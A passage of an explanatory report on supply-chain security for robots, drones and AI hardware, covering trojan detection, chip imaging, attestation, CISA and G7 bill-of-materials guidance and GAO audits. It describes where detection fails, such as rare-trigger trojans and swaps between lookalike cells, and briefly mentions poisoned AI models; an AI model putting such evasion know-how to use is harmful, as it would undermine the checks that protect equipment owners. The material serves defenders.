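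The bigger difficulty is finding a trusted chip to compare against. If every chip of a model contains the same trojan, an inspector who compares two of them will find no difference. A buyer with enough money can measure several chips and then destroy them to look inside. If they prove clean, their measurements can serve as the reference for the rest.

In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) look for changes in one chip's behaviour over time, so they don't need a trusted chip for comparison. They held a small probe over an FPGA while it encrypted data and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Software reduced each recording to a single number and sorted the numbers into groups. When a trojan activated halfway through a series of 1,000 encryptions, the numbers jumped from around 0.06 to around 0.8.

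The experiment covered four trojans, two that leaked the encryption key and two that switched encryption off. All four activated during the measurements. The paper's decision rule flags a chip only if at least about a fifth of its behaviour looks abnormal, so a trojan with a one-in-a-million trigger would pass. A trojan that was always active could also pass, because it would produce only one group of numbers.

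Sensors need separate checks because an attacker can alter the circuits that handle their signals before any digital chip receives them. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built sensor trojans that respond to outside signals such as ultrasound or laser light. They expect emission and impedance measurements to expose some added circuits, but not small changes to existing parts, such as a longer wire. A tester could also set off a simple trigger by exposing the sensor to many sounds, lights and radio signals, but trying every long or patterned signal would take too much time.

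### Imaging the chip

To examine the circuit itself, a laboratory removes the chip's package, grinds or etches away material and photographs what remains with an electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the design file. Unlike an electrical test, this can find a trojan that has never been triggered.

Endres Puschner and colleagues published the best-known trial of the method, *Red team vs. blue team*, in 2023. They used four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, all designed by team member Thorben Moos. The chips had already been made, so Moos could not plant trojans in them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, he instead altered the design files so that they no longer matched the chips. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

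In one study, researchers took several thousand images of chips' lowest layers, lined them up with the design files and compared each standard cell. They found 37 of the 40 differences between the chips and the files. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

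In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the vertical connections in each cell. Their comparison covers 24 of the changes, all of which Moos had made by swapping one cell for another.

| Chip | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
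| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 swaps, but on the 65-nanometre chip it misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. The older method did much better on that chip, so a laboratory would benefit from using both.

The method might still miss a skilled attacker's changes despite its perfect score on these swaps, because the 2023 team did not choose replacement cells for their resemblance to the originals. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between lookalike cells, neither method could reliably tell some pairs apart. Leaving the five most alike pairs out of a 28-nanometre test design added only 0.013 percent to its area and 0.022 percent to its power use.

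False alarms would also become a burden on larger chips. At the 2023 rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000. The processors that run AI models also tend to have features much smaller than 28 nanometres, and neither study tested features that small.

Analysing the 28-nanometre images took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of an analyst's time. Preparing and photographing the chip takes extra time, expensive equipment and skilled staff, and it destroys the chip, so the laboratory can examine only a sample. One chip may be enough if a foundry altered the whole production run. If someone replaced 1 percent of the chips during distribution, examining five would give only about a 5 percent chance of finding a bad one. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but reaching the necessary detail has so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size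 of a large building.

Most buyers can't use this method because it requires the design file. A company that buys a robot has no right to the design of the robot's processor, and the chip firm is unlikely to share it. The method suits a chip firm or a government that wants to check a foundry's work. It also assumes that the design contains no trojans, because a trojan already in the file would match the finished chip and go unnoticed. Searching the design for trojans is a separate task, and the leading AI detectors failed at it when Popryho and colleagues tested them on chips of commercial size.

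### How attestation works

All these checks describe a device on the day of the inspection. Attestation lets an owner check the firmware on every device each time it starts, without opening the case. It works only if the maker has built it in:

1. The maker puts a secret key in the device's hardware, where ordinary software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the device starts, each piece of code computes the hash of the next piece before running it. The hardware stores these measurements.
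3. Another computer, called the verifier, sends the device a random number.
4. The device signs the measurements and the random number with its secret key and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate. It also checks the random number, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of known values. If they differ, the owner can keep the device off the network.

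Many devices combine the measurements in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. For each new measurement *m*, the hardware replaces the old value *r* with

*r*′ = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the order in which it loaded. Malicious code that starts late cannot erase the record of how it got there, because it would have to find another series of measurements that gives the same result.

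Standards cover different parts of this process. NIST SP 800-193, US government guidance from 2018, explains how a device should protect its firmware, detect unauthorised changes and restore a good version. SPDM, from the industry group DMTF, sets a common message format, so a server's management controller can request measurements from an accelerator made by another firm. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an open design for the part of a chip that takes the measurements and protects the keys. Anyone can study the design, but a buyer still has to trust that the foundry manufactured the chip to match it.

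A correct report is good evidence that the device started with the expected code, but not that the code is trustworthy, because the known values the report is compared with usually come from the maker. A router running ENDLESSDOORS would have passed such a check because the implant was part of ZBT's official firmware.

A buyer can get stronger evidence if the maker publishes its source code and the tools that turn the code into firmware. An independent engineer can then read the code, build the firmware and check that its hash matches the official file's. Few makers of commercial robots offer this.

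Attestation can also miss an intruder who breaks in after start-up and runs code only in the device's working memory. Attestation does not measure circuits, so a trojan in the accelerator would leave the report unchanged. And a trojan in the part that signs the report could make altered firmware look genuine.

### Limiting the damage when checks fail

No combination of these checks can guarantee a clean machine, so owners also need to limit what a compromised one can do.

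Cutting a machine's internet access is often the cheapest protection against spying and remote control. It also stops automatic updates, so someone has to check new firmware and install it by hand, or known flaws will remain. If the machine needs an outside service, the owner can set the firewall to allow only that service's address.

Separating networks prevents one compromised machine from reaching everything else. A patrol robot may need to contact its control station, but it does not need access to the payroll system. Separation would have limited what an intruder could do through the tunnel in Unitree's Go1, but it does not stop a Bluetooth attack such as UniPwn.

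An independent hardware stop protects people near the machine. In the simplest version, a button or a separate radio opens a switch that cuts power to the motors without sending a signal through the main computer. The MiR100 factory robot falls short of this because its safety controller and main computer both plug into the same router. An owner can test a stop by disconnecting the main computer and pressing the button. Cutting the power alone is a poor choice for a drone over a crowd, which might also need a parachute.

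Parts from different makers can check one another. Suppose three computers each judge whether the path ahead is clear, and the robot follows the majority. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. If all three contain the same compromised chip, they may fail together and the chance stays at 1 percent. Three computers also cost more, weigh more and use more power, which matters on a small robot.

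Comparing readings from different kinds of sensors is often cheaper. Wang and colleagues recommend it for catching sensor trojans during operation, once they are triggered. If a tilt sensor suddenly indicates that a drone has rolled over while the camera shows a level horizon, the flight computer can treat the tilt reading as unreliable. The comparison fails if the attacker can influence both sensors or the computer that compares them.

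### A worked inspection of a robot

Suppose a power company buys 20 robot dogs to patrol its substations. They resemble the Go2, except that their main computers support attestation. Unknown to the company, the delivery contains five kinds of tampering. The table shows which checks would probably reveal each one.

| Tampering | Opening the robot | Firmware analysis | Traffic monitoring | Power measurement | Chip imaging | Attestation |
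|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cellular radio in all 20 | Yes | Perhaps | If it transmits | Perhaps | No | No |
| Remote-control program in the official firmware | No | Probably | If it connects | No | No | No |
| Altered firmware in one robot | No | Yes, in that robot | If it connects | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Cheap chip with a false label in one motor controller | Perhaps | No | No | Probably | Yes, for that chip | No |
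| Trojan in every AI accelerator that activates after 100 million images | No | No | No | Unlikely | Perhaps, with the design file | No |

The inspector first opens three robots and finds the cellular radio, which the parts list does not mention. Because the radio is in every robot, opening one would have been enough. The falsely labelled chip is in only one robot, and the inspector had a 15 percent chance of opening that robot.

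Attestation then checks all 20 main computers in a few minutes. Nineteen report the official firmware and one does not. The inspector copies that computer's memory and finds code that a reseller added. Attestation does not flag the remote-control program on the other 19, because the maker included it in the official firmware. An analyst finds the program after two weeks of work, helped by a 30-day traffic recording that shows the robots contacting an unfamiliar server every night.

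The company has no trusted motor controller to use as a reference, so the inspector compares the power use of the 20 controllers with one another. One differs clearly from the rest. A laboratory opens its main chip and finds that it is a cheaper model with a false label. This comparison would not have worked if all 20 controllers had contained the same false part.

None of the checks detected the accelerator trojan. The chip's maker would not release the design file, so the laboratory had nothing to compare its images of the chip with. During the 30-day recording, the cameras ran at 30 images a second, and the trojan's counter reached about 78 million images. The trojan would have activated about nine days after the inspection ended.

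The company removes the radios, replaces the bad chip, restores the altered robot's firmware and uses a firewall to block all the robots from the internet. It also fits a stop button that cuts power to the legs. After about nine more days of continuous patrols, all 20 robots begin to misjudge what their cameras see. The firewall doesn't prevent this because the trojan needs no connection, but a worker near one of the robots can still use the button to cut power to its legs.

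## What CISA advises buyers and operators to do

Few owners could afford an inspection like that one, so most rely on published advice. In the United States, much of it comes from CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security. CISA helps defend federal civilian networks and advises the companies and local governments that run power grids, water supplies and other essential services.

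CISA can give orders only to federal civilian agencies, through binding operational directives. One directive requires them to fix flaws that attackers are known to have used, such as the login bypass in AMI's management controllers. The directives do not apply to the armed forces, private companies or local police.

In February 2026, CISA issued a directive on "edge devices", such as routers and firewalls, that their makers no longer support. It would not necessarily cover a newer router that still gets patches but contains a program like ENDLESSDOORS. The rest of the guidance described here is voluntary unless a buyer writes it into a contract.

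### Advice on drones, from 2019 to 2024

CISA's first detailed advice for drone operators, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Operating Commercial Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UASs)* (June 2019), is mostly about installing software safely. It advises operators to download software on a computer that is not connected to their main network, compare the file's hash with the one on the maker's website and scan the file for viruses. It also advises them to turn off automatic updates, so that every later update goes through the same checks. During flights, operators should disconnect the drone and its phone or tablet from the internet, and consider recording wireless traffic on some flights.

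The 2019 guide does not mention China, but in January 2024 CISA and the FBI published *Cybersecurity Guidance: Chinese-Manufactured Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which describes three ways a drone could expose its owner's data. The phone or controller that flies the drone can send data over the internet. A firmware update from a Chinese company could add data collection the owner doesn't know about. And a drone or docking station connected to the owner's network could gather information besides flight records, such as a site's layout.

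The agencies' main argument rests on Chinese law. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services, and the 2021 Data Security Law gives the government more control over data that companies hold. Rules from 2021 also require makers to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so Chinese officials could learn of a flaw and exploit it before the drone's owner knows about it.

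These laws are a good reason to think that Beijing could demand data from a drone maker, although some specialists in Chinese law read the duty to cooperate more narrowly. They are not evidence that any drone sends data to its maker. Chemical Facility Security News (2024) noted that the guidance identifies no known transfer of data from a Chinese-made drone to the Chinese government. CISA and the FBI published the guidance without any firmware analysis or recorded network traffic, whereas CISA tested the Contec patient monitor before warning hospitals about it. The agencies may have had secret evidence that buyers cannot assess.

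All three routes in the 2024 guidance lead to data theft. CISA's current drone page also mentions unauthorised control, but neither document gives much advice to owners who fear that an attacker could make a drone fail at a chosen time.

The 2024 advice follows a drone through four stages:

1. When planning, an organisation should treat drones as computers and keep them on a separate network. It should also adopt "zero trust", which means checking the identity of every user and device at each connection, even inside its own network.
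2. When buying, it should find out where the drone comes from, which country's laws apply to the maker and where the maker stores data. In the accompanying announcement, CISA's *Release Cybersecurity Guidance on Chinese-Manufactured UAS for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*, the agency encouraged operators to choose secure drones from US companies.
3. When maintaining the drone, it should take firmware only from the maker or another trusted source, and test each update in isolation before installing it. It should also check the drone's logs for anything unusual.
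4. When flying, it should use the latest firmware, encrypt the drone's data and avoid streaming live video to the internet. Afterwards it should delete the pictures, location history and flight records from the drone.

On its current drone page, CISA also recommends turning on Local Data Mode, a setting that stops a drone from sending data during flights. The setting helps prevent accidental sharing, but the drone's maker writes the software that enforces it, so an owner who distrusts the maker would have to record the drone's traffic to confirm that it works.

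### What a hardware bill of materials contains

A buyer needs to know who made a drone's parts to judge where the drone comes from. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) proposes a common format for an HBOM, which is a structured list of a product's parts. Staff from government agencies and companies such as Dell, HP, Microsoft and Qualcomm wrote the framework. The group had no member whose main business was drones or robots.

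The framework sorts its fields into seven groups: the list itself, the finished product, the companies involved, their locations, and each part's description, technical details and production. A part that contains smaller parts gets its own list, so a drone's list leads to the camera's list, which includes the chips inside the camera.

An entry for a camera module and its main chip might look like this. The companies and values are invented, but the fields come from the framework.

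| Field | Camera module | Image-processing chip inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northlight Optics | Corvel Semiconductor |
| Manufacturer | Harbour Assembly, a contract factory | Eastern Foundry, Fab 3 |
| Place of manufacture | Shenzhen, China | Hsinchu, Taiwan |
| Assembly and test site | Field applies only to chips | Penang, Malaysia |
| Manufacturer's part number | NL-410 | CV-2208 |
| Version as shipped | Hardware 2.1, firmware 4.0.3 | Hardware 1.0 |
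| Chip process | Field applies only to chips | 28 nm |
| Date code | Week 14 of 2026 | Week 40 of 2025 |
| Quantity | 1 per drone | 1 per camera |

Suppose a power company owns 40 drones of several brands, and the US government restricts the chip maker Corvel. If the power company has a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) for each drone, it can search them for Corvel's name and find every drone with one of its chips. Without HBOMs, it would have to ask each drone maker, which might have to ask its own suppliers. CISA notes that a supplier's assurance of compliance applies only to the moment it was given, while an HBOM stays useful when the rules change. The Royal Navy would have learned more about the cameras on its K3 Scout boats from an HBOM than it did from the label "NDAA-compliant".

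The company could also search for factories that supply parts to several brands, which would reveal some of the common-cause risk in a mixed fleet. If someone found a trojan in one chip, the foundry and date code would help identify other drones at risk.

Searching is hard because companies and parts have several names. For example, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 processor is also called the SM8350, and one kind of Samsung memory has 21 part numbers. A restricted company may also sell equipment through a subsidiary with a different name.

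An HBOM contains little information about firmware. The camera's entry gives the version number, which lets a buyer check whether a patch is missing. The framework also has a field for the firmware's provider, but CISA did not propose a way to check where the code came from. A buyer could not tell from the entry that the camera sends a heartbeat signal to a server abroad.

An HBOM also includes only the parts its author knows about and chooses to disclose. A maker that hid a cellular radio on purpose would leave it off, and so would one that did not know its contractor had added it. The list still helps if someone opens the drone and finds an unlisted part, because the maker would have to explain it. The framework leaves open how a buyer could verify a list and what right a customer has to demand one.

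It is unclear how many makers now provide HBOMs. In 2023, CISA expected the format to need trials and more work before companies could exchange the lists easily. India's computer emergency agency has since issued technical guidelines that cover HBOMs. But guidance on AI systems from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, published in May 2026, calls for a link to an HBOM only where one exists, so the G7 evidently did not expect every AI system to have one.

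### Software and AI bills of materials

Lists of software are more established. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026, sets out what such a list should contain. CISA wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and 15 agencies from 13 other countries. The document replaces a US government version from 2021 and creates no new legal requirements.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) names each software component, its producer, its version and the other components it depends on. CISA and its partners count firmware as a component. The 2026 version of the guidance adds a hash for each component, and says the SBOM's author should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. The maker should issue a new SBOM with every update.

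Under the new version, the list should also state when in the software's development it was generated. A list generated from the source code will miss anything added later, such as a program inserted just before the maker signs the firmware. A list generated from the finished firmware could include that program, but possibly under a false name like the one ENDLESSDOORS used. The hash would not match the genuine program's, but this would not prove tampering, because makers often compile their own copies of Linux programs, which also changes the hash.

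The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of many connected products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, and the main duties apply from December 2027. Makers do not have to publish their SBOMs, so the law will help regulators more directly than buyers.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) extended the idea to AI in its May guidance, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. CISA published it jointly with the European Commission and the cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts this voluntary guidance with parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act that will be binding once in effect.

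An AI bill of materials should identify each model and its training data, along with the system's other software, security measures and performance. For hardware, the guidance recommends only a link to an existing hardware bill of materials (HBOM). It lists firmware as one example of the software needed to run the system. It does not mention drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware, but a maker could list them among the libraries or runtime software.

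The guidance also calls for a hash of each model file. Checking the hash would reveal a swapped file but not an attack inside the accelerator like the one Warnecke and colleagues describe.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a field for how much a system decides on its own. It agreed that this would help assess the damage from a compromise, but did not include it as a separate field, noting that some countries might deal with autonomy through safety rules. A list that meets the minimum therefore need not state whether a robot acts without a person's approval.

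### The NSA and allied guidance on AI supply chains

A separate guide from March 2026, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, began as an Australian publication. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined the revised version. The NSA signed for the United States, and CISA is not listed.

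The guide lists hardware as one of six parts of the AI supply chain, alongside data, models, software, infrastructure and outside services (TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*). In the 16-page New Zealand edition, infrastructure and hardware together take up about one page, while data and models take up six. The Australian summary of significant changes lists no changes to the hardware page.

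Some of the general advice also applies to hardware. NCSC-NZ's edition of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* recommends identifying every manufacturer, distributor and subcontractor, and considering who has access to the hardware. Organisations should also require bills of materials for AI and software, and put security duties into their contracts.

In a passage about training data, the agencies acknowledge that hashes and digital signatures cannot reveal changes made before the data was published. The same limit applies to firmware. For important systems, they suggest training several models on different data and comparing their answers, because a poisoned model may disagree with the others. This comparison would not expose a trojan in an accelerator that all the models shared.

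### How the advice would work against real tampering

The table applies the main recommendations to altered firmware, hidden parts and remote access points.

| Advice | Altered firmware | Hidden parts | Remote access points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an update's hash with the maker's | Catches changes made after release | No help | No help |
| Test updates in isolation | Catches changes that act during the test | Little help | Catches connections attempted during the test |
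| Keep the machine off the internet and the main network | Limits spying, but not sabotage | Does not stop a hidden cellular radio | Blocks most, but not Bluetooth |
| Request a software bill of materials | Reveals components with known flaws | No help | Reveals only what the maker lists |
| Request a hardware bill of materials | Gives version numbers | Exposes extra parts if someone opens the machine | Lists the declared radios |

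Isolation is the most useful measure in the table. It would have kept outsiders from reaching a Unitree Go1 or a DJI Romo over the internet. Testing an update on an isolated network would probably have exposed ENDLESSDOORS.

The advice is much weaker against sabotage, because a hidden function with a delayed trigger could stay inactive until after the test. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) names the chip's foundry but does not describe the circuit the foundry actually made. This gap may be acceptable for a surveying drone, and CISA did not write its drone advice for weapons.

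### Patching quickly or distrusting the update

CISA's advice leaves operators of Chinese-made drones with a dilemma. CISA advises operators to fly with the latest firmware, because attackers know about flaws in old versions. But CISA and the FBI also warn that the latest firmware from a Chinese maker might itself be malicious.

CISA's advice to take updates "only from a trusted source" does not help an owner who distrusts a drone's maker if the drone accepts only firmware with the maker's signature. That owner has to use the maker's updates or go without. Chinese rules on reporting flaws make the choice harder. An owner worried about Chinese intelligence has reason to avoid the maker's updates, but also reason to install them quickly, because officials in Beijing may have known about the flaws they fix for weeks.

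As a rough example, suppose an unpatched drone has a 0.1 percent chance each day of being hijacked through a known flaw. Waiting 30 days to install the patch then carries a risk of about 3 percent. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 is malicious, and that other people would discover half of the malicious ones within those 30 days. Waiting would then avoid a malicious update 0.05 percent of the time. On these figures, waiting adds about 60 times as much risk as it removes.

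Now suppose keeping the drone off the internet cuts the daily risk to 0.001 percent. The risk from waiting falls to about 0.03 percent, slightly less than the 0.05 percent risk that waiting removes, so waiting is now better. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many updates are malicious, but the comparison shows why isolation should come first. It gives the owner time to test updates. Staying off the internet doesn't protect against a Bluetooth flaw like UniPwn, so the owner should patch that kind of flaw quickly or keep the machine switched off.

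The calculation weights all losses equally, although a malicious update could disable every drone at once, while an attacker using a known flaw might affect only one. An owner who would suffer badly from losing the whole fleet has more reason to test each update first, or to install it on a few drones and watch them before updating the rest.

In 2019, CISA advised turning off automatic updates and downloading each file by hand. This also makes it harder for a maker to send a malicious update to only one customer. Posting the malicious file on a public page is riskier for the maker, because researchers may examine it. The maker could still show different files to different visitors, but customers who compared hashes would notice the difference.

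### Whether a small police force or utility could follow the advice

CISA and the FBI wrote the 2024 guidance for infrastructure operators and for state, local and tribal governments, many of which have no security specialist. A police force with five drones could follow the simpler parts in an afternoon. It could buy a laptop only for the drones, turn on Local Data Mode, set up a separate Wi-Fi network and start regularly deleting flight data.

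Other parts of the advice would be difficult to follow. Zero trust usually means redesigning the whole organisation's network, and no one can spot an unusual entry in a drone's logs without knowing what its normal logs look like. A small buyer also has little power to demand an HBOM from a large maker, though it might get one by buying through a state contract with many other agencies.

Testing updates thoroughly would be the greatest burden. If the maker released six updates a year and an analyst needed two weeks to search each for hidden functions, the work would take almost a quarter of the analyst's year. It would be more realistic for an officer to install each update on one drone and record its traffic on an isolated network for a few days. This basic test would at least catch a program as poorly hidden as ENDLESSDOORS.

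Small organisations would do better to share the work of testing updates. CISA's 2019 guide recommended joining an information sharing and analysis centre, a non-profit body through which infrastructure operators exchange warnings. Such a centre, or a state police laboratory, could test each update once and send the tested file's hash to the organisations it serves. A local police force would then only need to compare that hash with the hash of its own download. If the two differed, the force might have received a file meant for it alone, and could send it to the centre or laboratory before anyone installed it.

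## What GAO found when it audited federal agencies

Federal agencies have far more money and staff than a local police force, and they have had official guidance on supply-chain risk since 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked whether they follow that guidance. GAO examines an agency's records, interviews its officials and publishes recommendations. It cannot order an agency to act, but Congress can do so by changing the law or withholding money.

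By June 2024, federal agencies had carried out 1,043 of the 1,610 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010, or about 65 percent, according to GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2024).

### The seven practices

For GAO's *Information Technology* (2020), auditors chose seven "foundational" practices from the guidance of NIST, the US standards agency. Together they make up a basic programme of supply chain risk management, the process by which an organisation identifies, assesses and reduces the risks its suppliers bring:

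1. Executive oversight: a senior official or group leads the work, and other senior staff have defined duties.
2. Strategy: the agency writes down how much risk it will accept and how it will assess, respond to and monitor risks over a product's life.
3. Supply-chain mapping: the agency records who designs, makes, ships and handles the products it buys.
4. Agency-wide risk assessment: the agency combines and ranks the risks from all its offices, and regularly updates the results.
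5. Supplier review: staff investigate a supplier before signing a contract or placing an order.
6. Contract requirements: contracts contain security terms, such as a ban on counterfeits or a duty to report incidents.
7. Detection: staff follow set procedures to find counterfeit and compromised products before anyone puts them into use.

The first six practices deal with people, plans and suppliers. Only the seventh requires anyone to examine the product, so it matters most when a supplier lies or doesn't know that someone else has altered the product.

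GAO describes two kinds of detection. Staff can compare a product's barcodes, logos and part numbers with its paperwork, or test whether the product is genuine and free of unwanted functions. Checking labels is cheap and catches carelessly made counterfeits, but it would not have caught ENDLESSDOORS, because the routers were genuine.

Several examples in the audit, which GAO took from a 2019 CISA report, show that a product can be compromised even if its label is accurate. An American phone company bought firmware from a foreign supplier, and the firmware copied users' call and text histories and sent them to a foreign server every 72 hours. In another case, a factory making network switches for an American company put malicious code into the switches' memory devices during production.

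### Civilian agencies in 2020

GAO compared the policies and procedures of 23 large civilian agencies with the seven practices. None had all seven fully in place, and 14 had none of them, even in part. One of those 14 later gave GAO evidence that it had set up executive oversight in June 2020. The table also includes the Defense Department, which GAO audited later.

| Practice | Civilian agencies: in full | In part | Not at all | Defense Department, 2023 |
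|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 3 | 2 | 18 | In full |
| Strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 | In part |
| Supply-chain mapping | 3 | 1 | 19 | In full |
| Agency-wide risk assessment | 0 | 0 | 23 | In full |
| Supplier review | 6 | 0 | 17 | In part |
| Contract requirements | 0 | 2 | 21 | In full |
| Detection | 3 | 0 | 20 | In part |

GAO assessed 23 agencies against seven practices, and 16 of the 161 resulting ratings were full passes. It made 145 recommendations, the same as the number of ratings that fell short.

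A full pass on detection may not show that an agency can find altered firmware or a hardware trojan. GAO's example of a successful agency had procedures that included a visual inspection of all new purchases before use, which might reveal a fake logo or a broken seal but would not reveal either of those. The public cannot tell which three agencies passed, because GAO replaced the agencies' names with numbers for security reasons.

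The auditors relied on documents and interviews and did not test equipment. This could make an agency look worse than it was. Officials at six agencies, for example, said they had executive oversight but could not demonstrate it. The audit also left out national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence systems and computers built into weapons.

Eleven agencies said they were waiting for more federal guidance, mainly from a new council to coordinate supply-chain security. GAO did not accept this as a reason for delay, because the White House budget office had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016 and NIST had already explained how.

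The security chief of one agency objected that it had too few systems at risk to justify a separate programme. Going without one could be sensible on a small budget, but the federal requirement still applied. Officials at another agency said information about their suppliers' suppliers would soon be out of date. This is a problem for a general map of companies, but less of a problem for a hardware bill of materials, because the parts in a delivered drone stay the same until someone replaces them.

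Seventeen agencies agreed with all of GAO's recommendations to them, and one rejected every recommendation. In May 2021, Industrial Cyber reported that six of the 23 agencies had sent GAO updates and that none had fully carried out the recommendations. By February 2023, agencies had completed 46 of the 145 recommendations, or 32 percent.

That appears to be the latest public count. The recommendations are in a restricted version of the audit, and GAO's web page for *Information Technology* does not show their status. The agencies may have done much more since 2023, but outsiders cannot easily check.

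### The Defense Department in 2023

The Defense Department did better, with four practices fully in place and three partly in place, according to GAO's *Information and Communications Technology* (2023). It was still working on its strategy, supplier reviews and detection procedures. The audit again covered policies for systems outside the national security category, although some of those policies also apply to weapons.

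The department had some useful ways to detect counterfeit or altered parts. The Air Force checked whether hardware and software from its suppliers were genuine, and it analyzed software code for signs of tampering. Contract rules required certain suppliers to test electronic parts for counterfeits and to isolate and report any they found.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for all the armed services, had a programme to detect counterfeits, but its manager agreed that it applied mainly to spare and replacement parts. This left a gap in new equipment, so a replacement circuit board for an old aircraft might be inspected more closely than the boards in a new drone.

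Defense officials told GAO that they had only just finished trials of software for investigating suppliers and had little money set aside for the work. They also argued that each armed service should review suppliers in its own way because their missions differ. GAO accepted that the services needed their own processes but warned that a single service might lack the resources to investigate companies several steps down the supply chain. A central office would also be better able to notice that two services depended on the same suspect factory.

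GAO made one recommendation for each unfinished practice, and the department agreed with all three. The department completed the strategy in July 2024. In October 2026, GAO's web page for *Information and Communications Technology* still listed the other two recommendations as open, although the department had planned to finish its detection procedures by March 2025 and its supplier reviews by December 2025. GAO's notes on those recommendations describe nothing later than July 2024, so the department may have made progress that GAO has not confirmed.

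### Foreign suppliers and the F-35's magnets

An agency has to know who its suppliers are before it can review them. The Defense Department estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers help make its weapons and other goods, and GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) reports that the department knows little about most of them.

The government's main purchasing database records one country of origin for each purchase, not the countries that supplied the parts. For fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it listed the United States as the origin for about 96 percent of the department's spending on goods. It also listed the United States for 114 of 115 contracts related to the F-35 fighter jet, which has suppliers in several countries.

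The figures for chips are even more misleading. The department spent $1.3 billion directly on one class of chips, and the database lists nearly all of that spending as American. But the department estimates that 88 percent of all microelectronics production is overseas, along with 98 percent of assembly, packaging and testing. The database and the estimate could both be correct, because the database does not count the chips inside products such as radios and drones.

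The department has tried to fill the gap by mapping its supply chains. By April 2025, it knew the country of origin for the first two tiers of suppliers (the main contractor's direct suppliers and the companies that sell to them) for 30,000 of the F-35's roughly 40,000 parts. Officials estimated that these suppliers made up less than 10 percent of all the companies that provide components and raw materials for those parts.

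A similar map of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that can carry missiles, covered the main contractor and three tiers of suppliers. The companies were mostly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate, deeper study then found Chinese involvement lower in the supply chain, which shows that a map of only the upper tiers can make a weapon's supply chain look safer than it is. The Chinese involvement could be anything from raw metal to a finished chip, so it is not evidence that anyone has compromised the drone.

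Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main contractor, told the Defense Department in 2023 and again in 2024 that it had found Chinese magnets in the jet's supply chain. US law bans certain Chinese magnets from military equipment. The department stopped production for several months while it looked for other suppliers. It concluded that the magnets posed no safety risk and issued two waivers to accept jets containing them. GAO observed that without Lockheed's disclosures, the department might never have known where the magnets came from.

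The case is evidence that the department could not trace the origin of its parts, but not that anyone tampered with them. A magnet contains no code or circuits, so it cannot send data or respond to a trigger, and nobody reported that these magnets were defective. However, a buyer who cannot find out which country a magnet came from will probably have as much trouble tracing a small controller chip, which could contain a hidden function.

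A less well-known discovery at the F-35 factory relates more closely to remote access. During a visit, defence officials noticed robot arms on the assembly line from a German manufacturer that now belongs to a Chinese company. They investigated and found no effect on the jets' safety or quality, but did find some cybersecurity concerns. Lockheed said it disconnected the robots from the internet. GAO does not suggest that anyone had misused them. The case shows that a supplier review can go out of date when the supplier's ownership changes.

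#### Why suppliers do not volunteer the information

The department has mostly relied on suppliers to share information voluntarily. The Defense Logistics Agency asked 63 of them for details of their supply chains. Thirty-seven agreed, 22 refused or did not reply, and four were still deciding. Only five had given complete answers by the time of the audit. Some suppliers pointed out that their contracts did not require them to share this information, while others did not want to reveal trade secrets.

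Suppliers also have a financial reason not to search their supply chains thoroughly or report problems. A defence official told GAO that the magnet discoveries had halted F-35 production for six months at a time and stopped payments to the contractor. Officials said the department would probably need to consider protecting suppliers from penalties when they report a problem.

Commercial software can infer some supply relationships from shipping records, company filings and press releases. In a 2024 assessment, the Air Force found three such tools to be 60 to 70 percent accurate. They missed some suppliers and reported risks that did not exist. The tools can help a buyer decide where to investigate, but it would be unwise to approve or reject a part based only on their results.

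GAO recommended that the department:

- set priorities, deadlines and resources for sharing supply-chain information between its offices
- put one organisation in charge of adopting methods that private companies already use to trace their suppliers
- test the costs and benefits of requiring contractors to reveal where parts come from.

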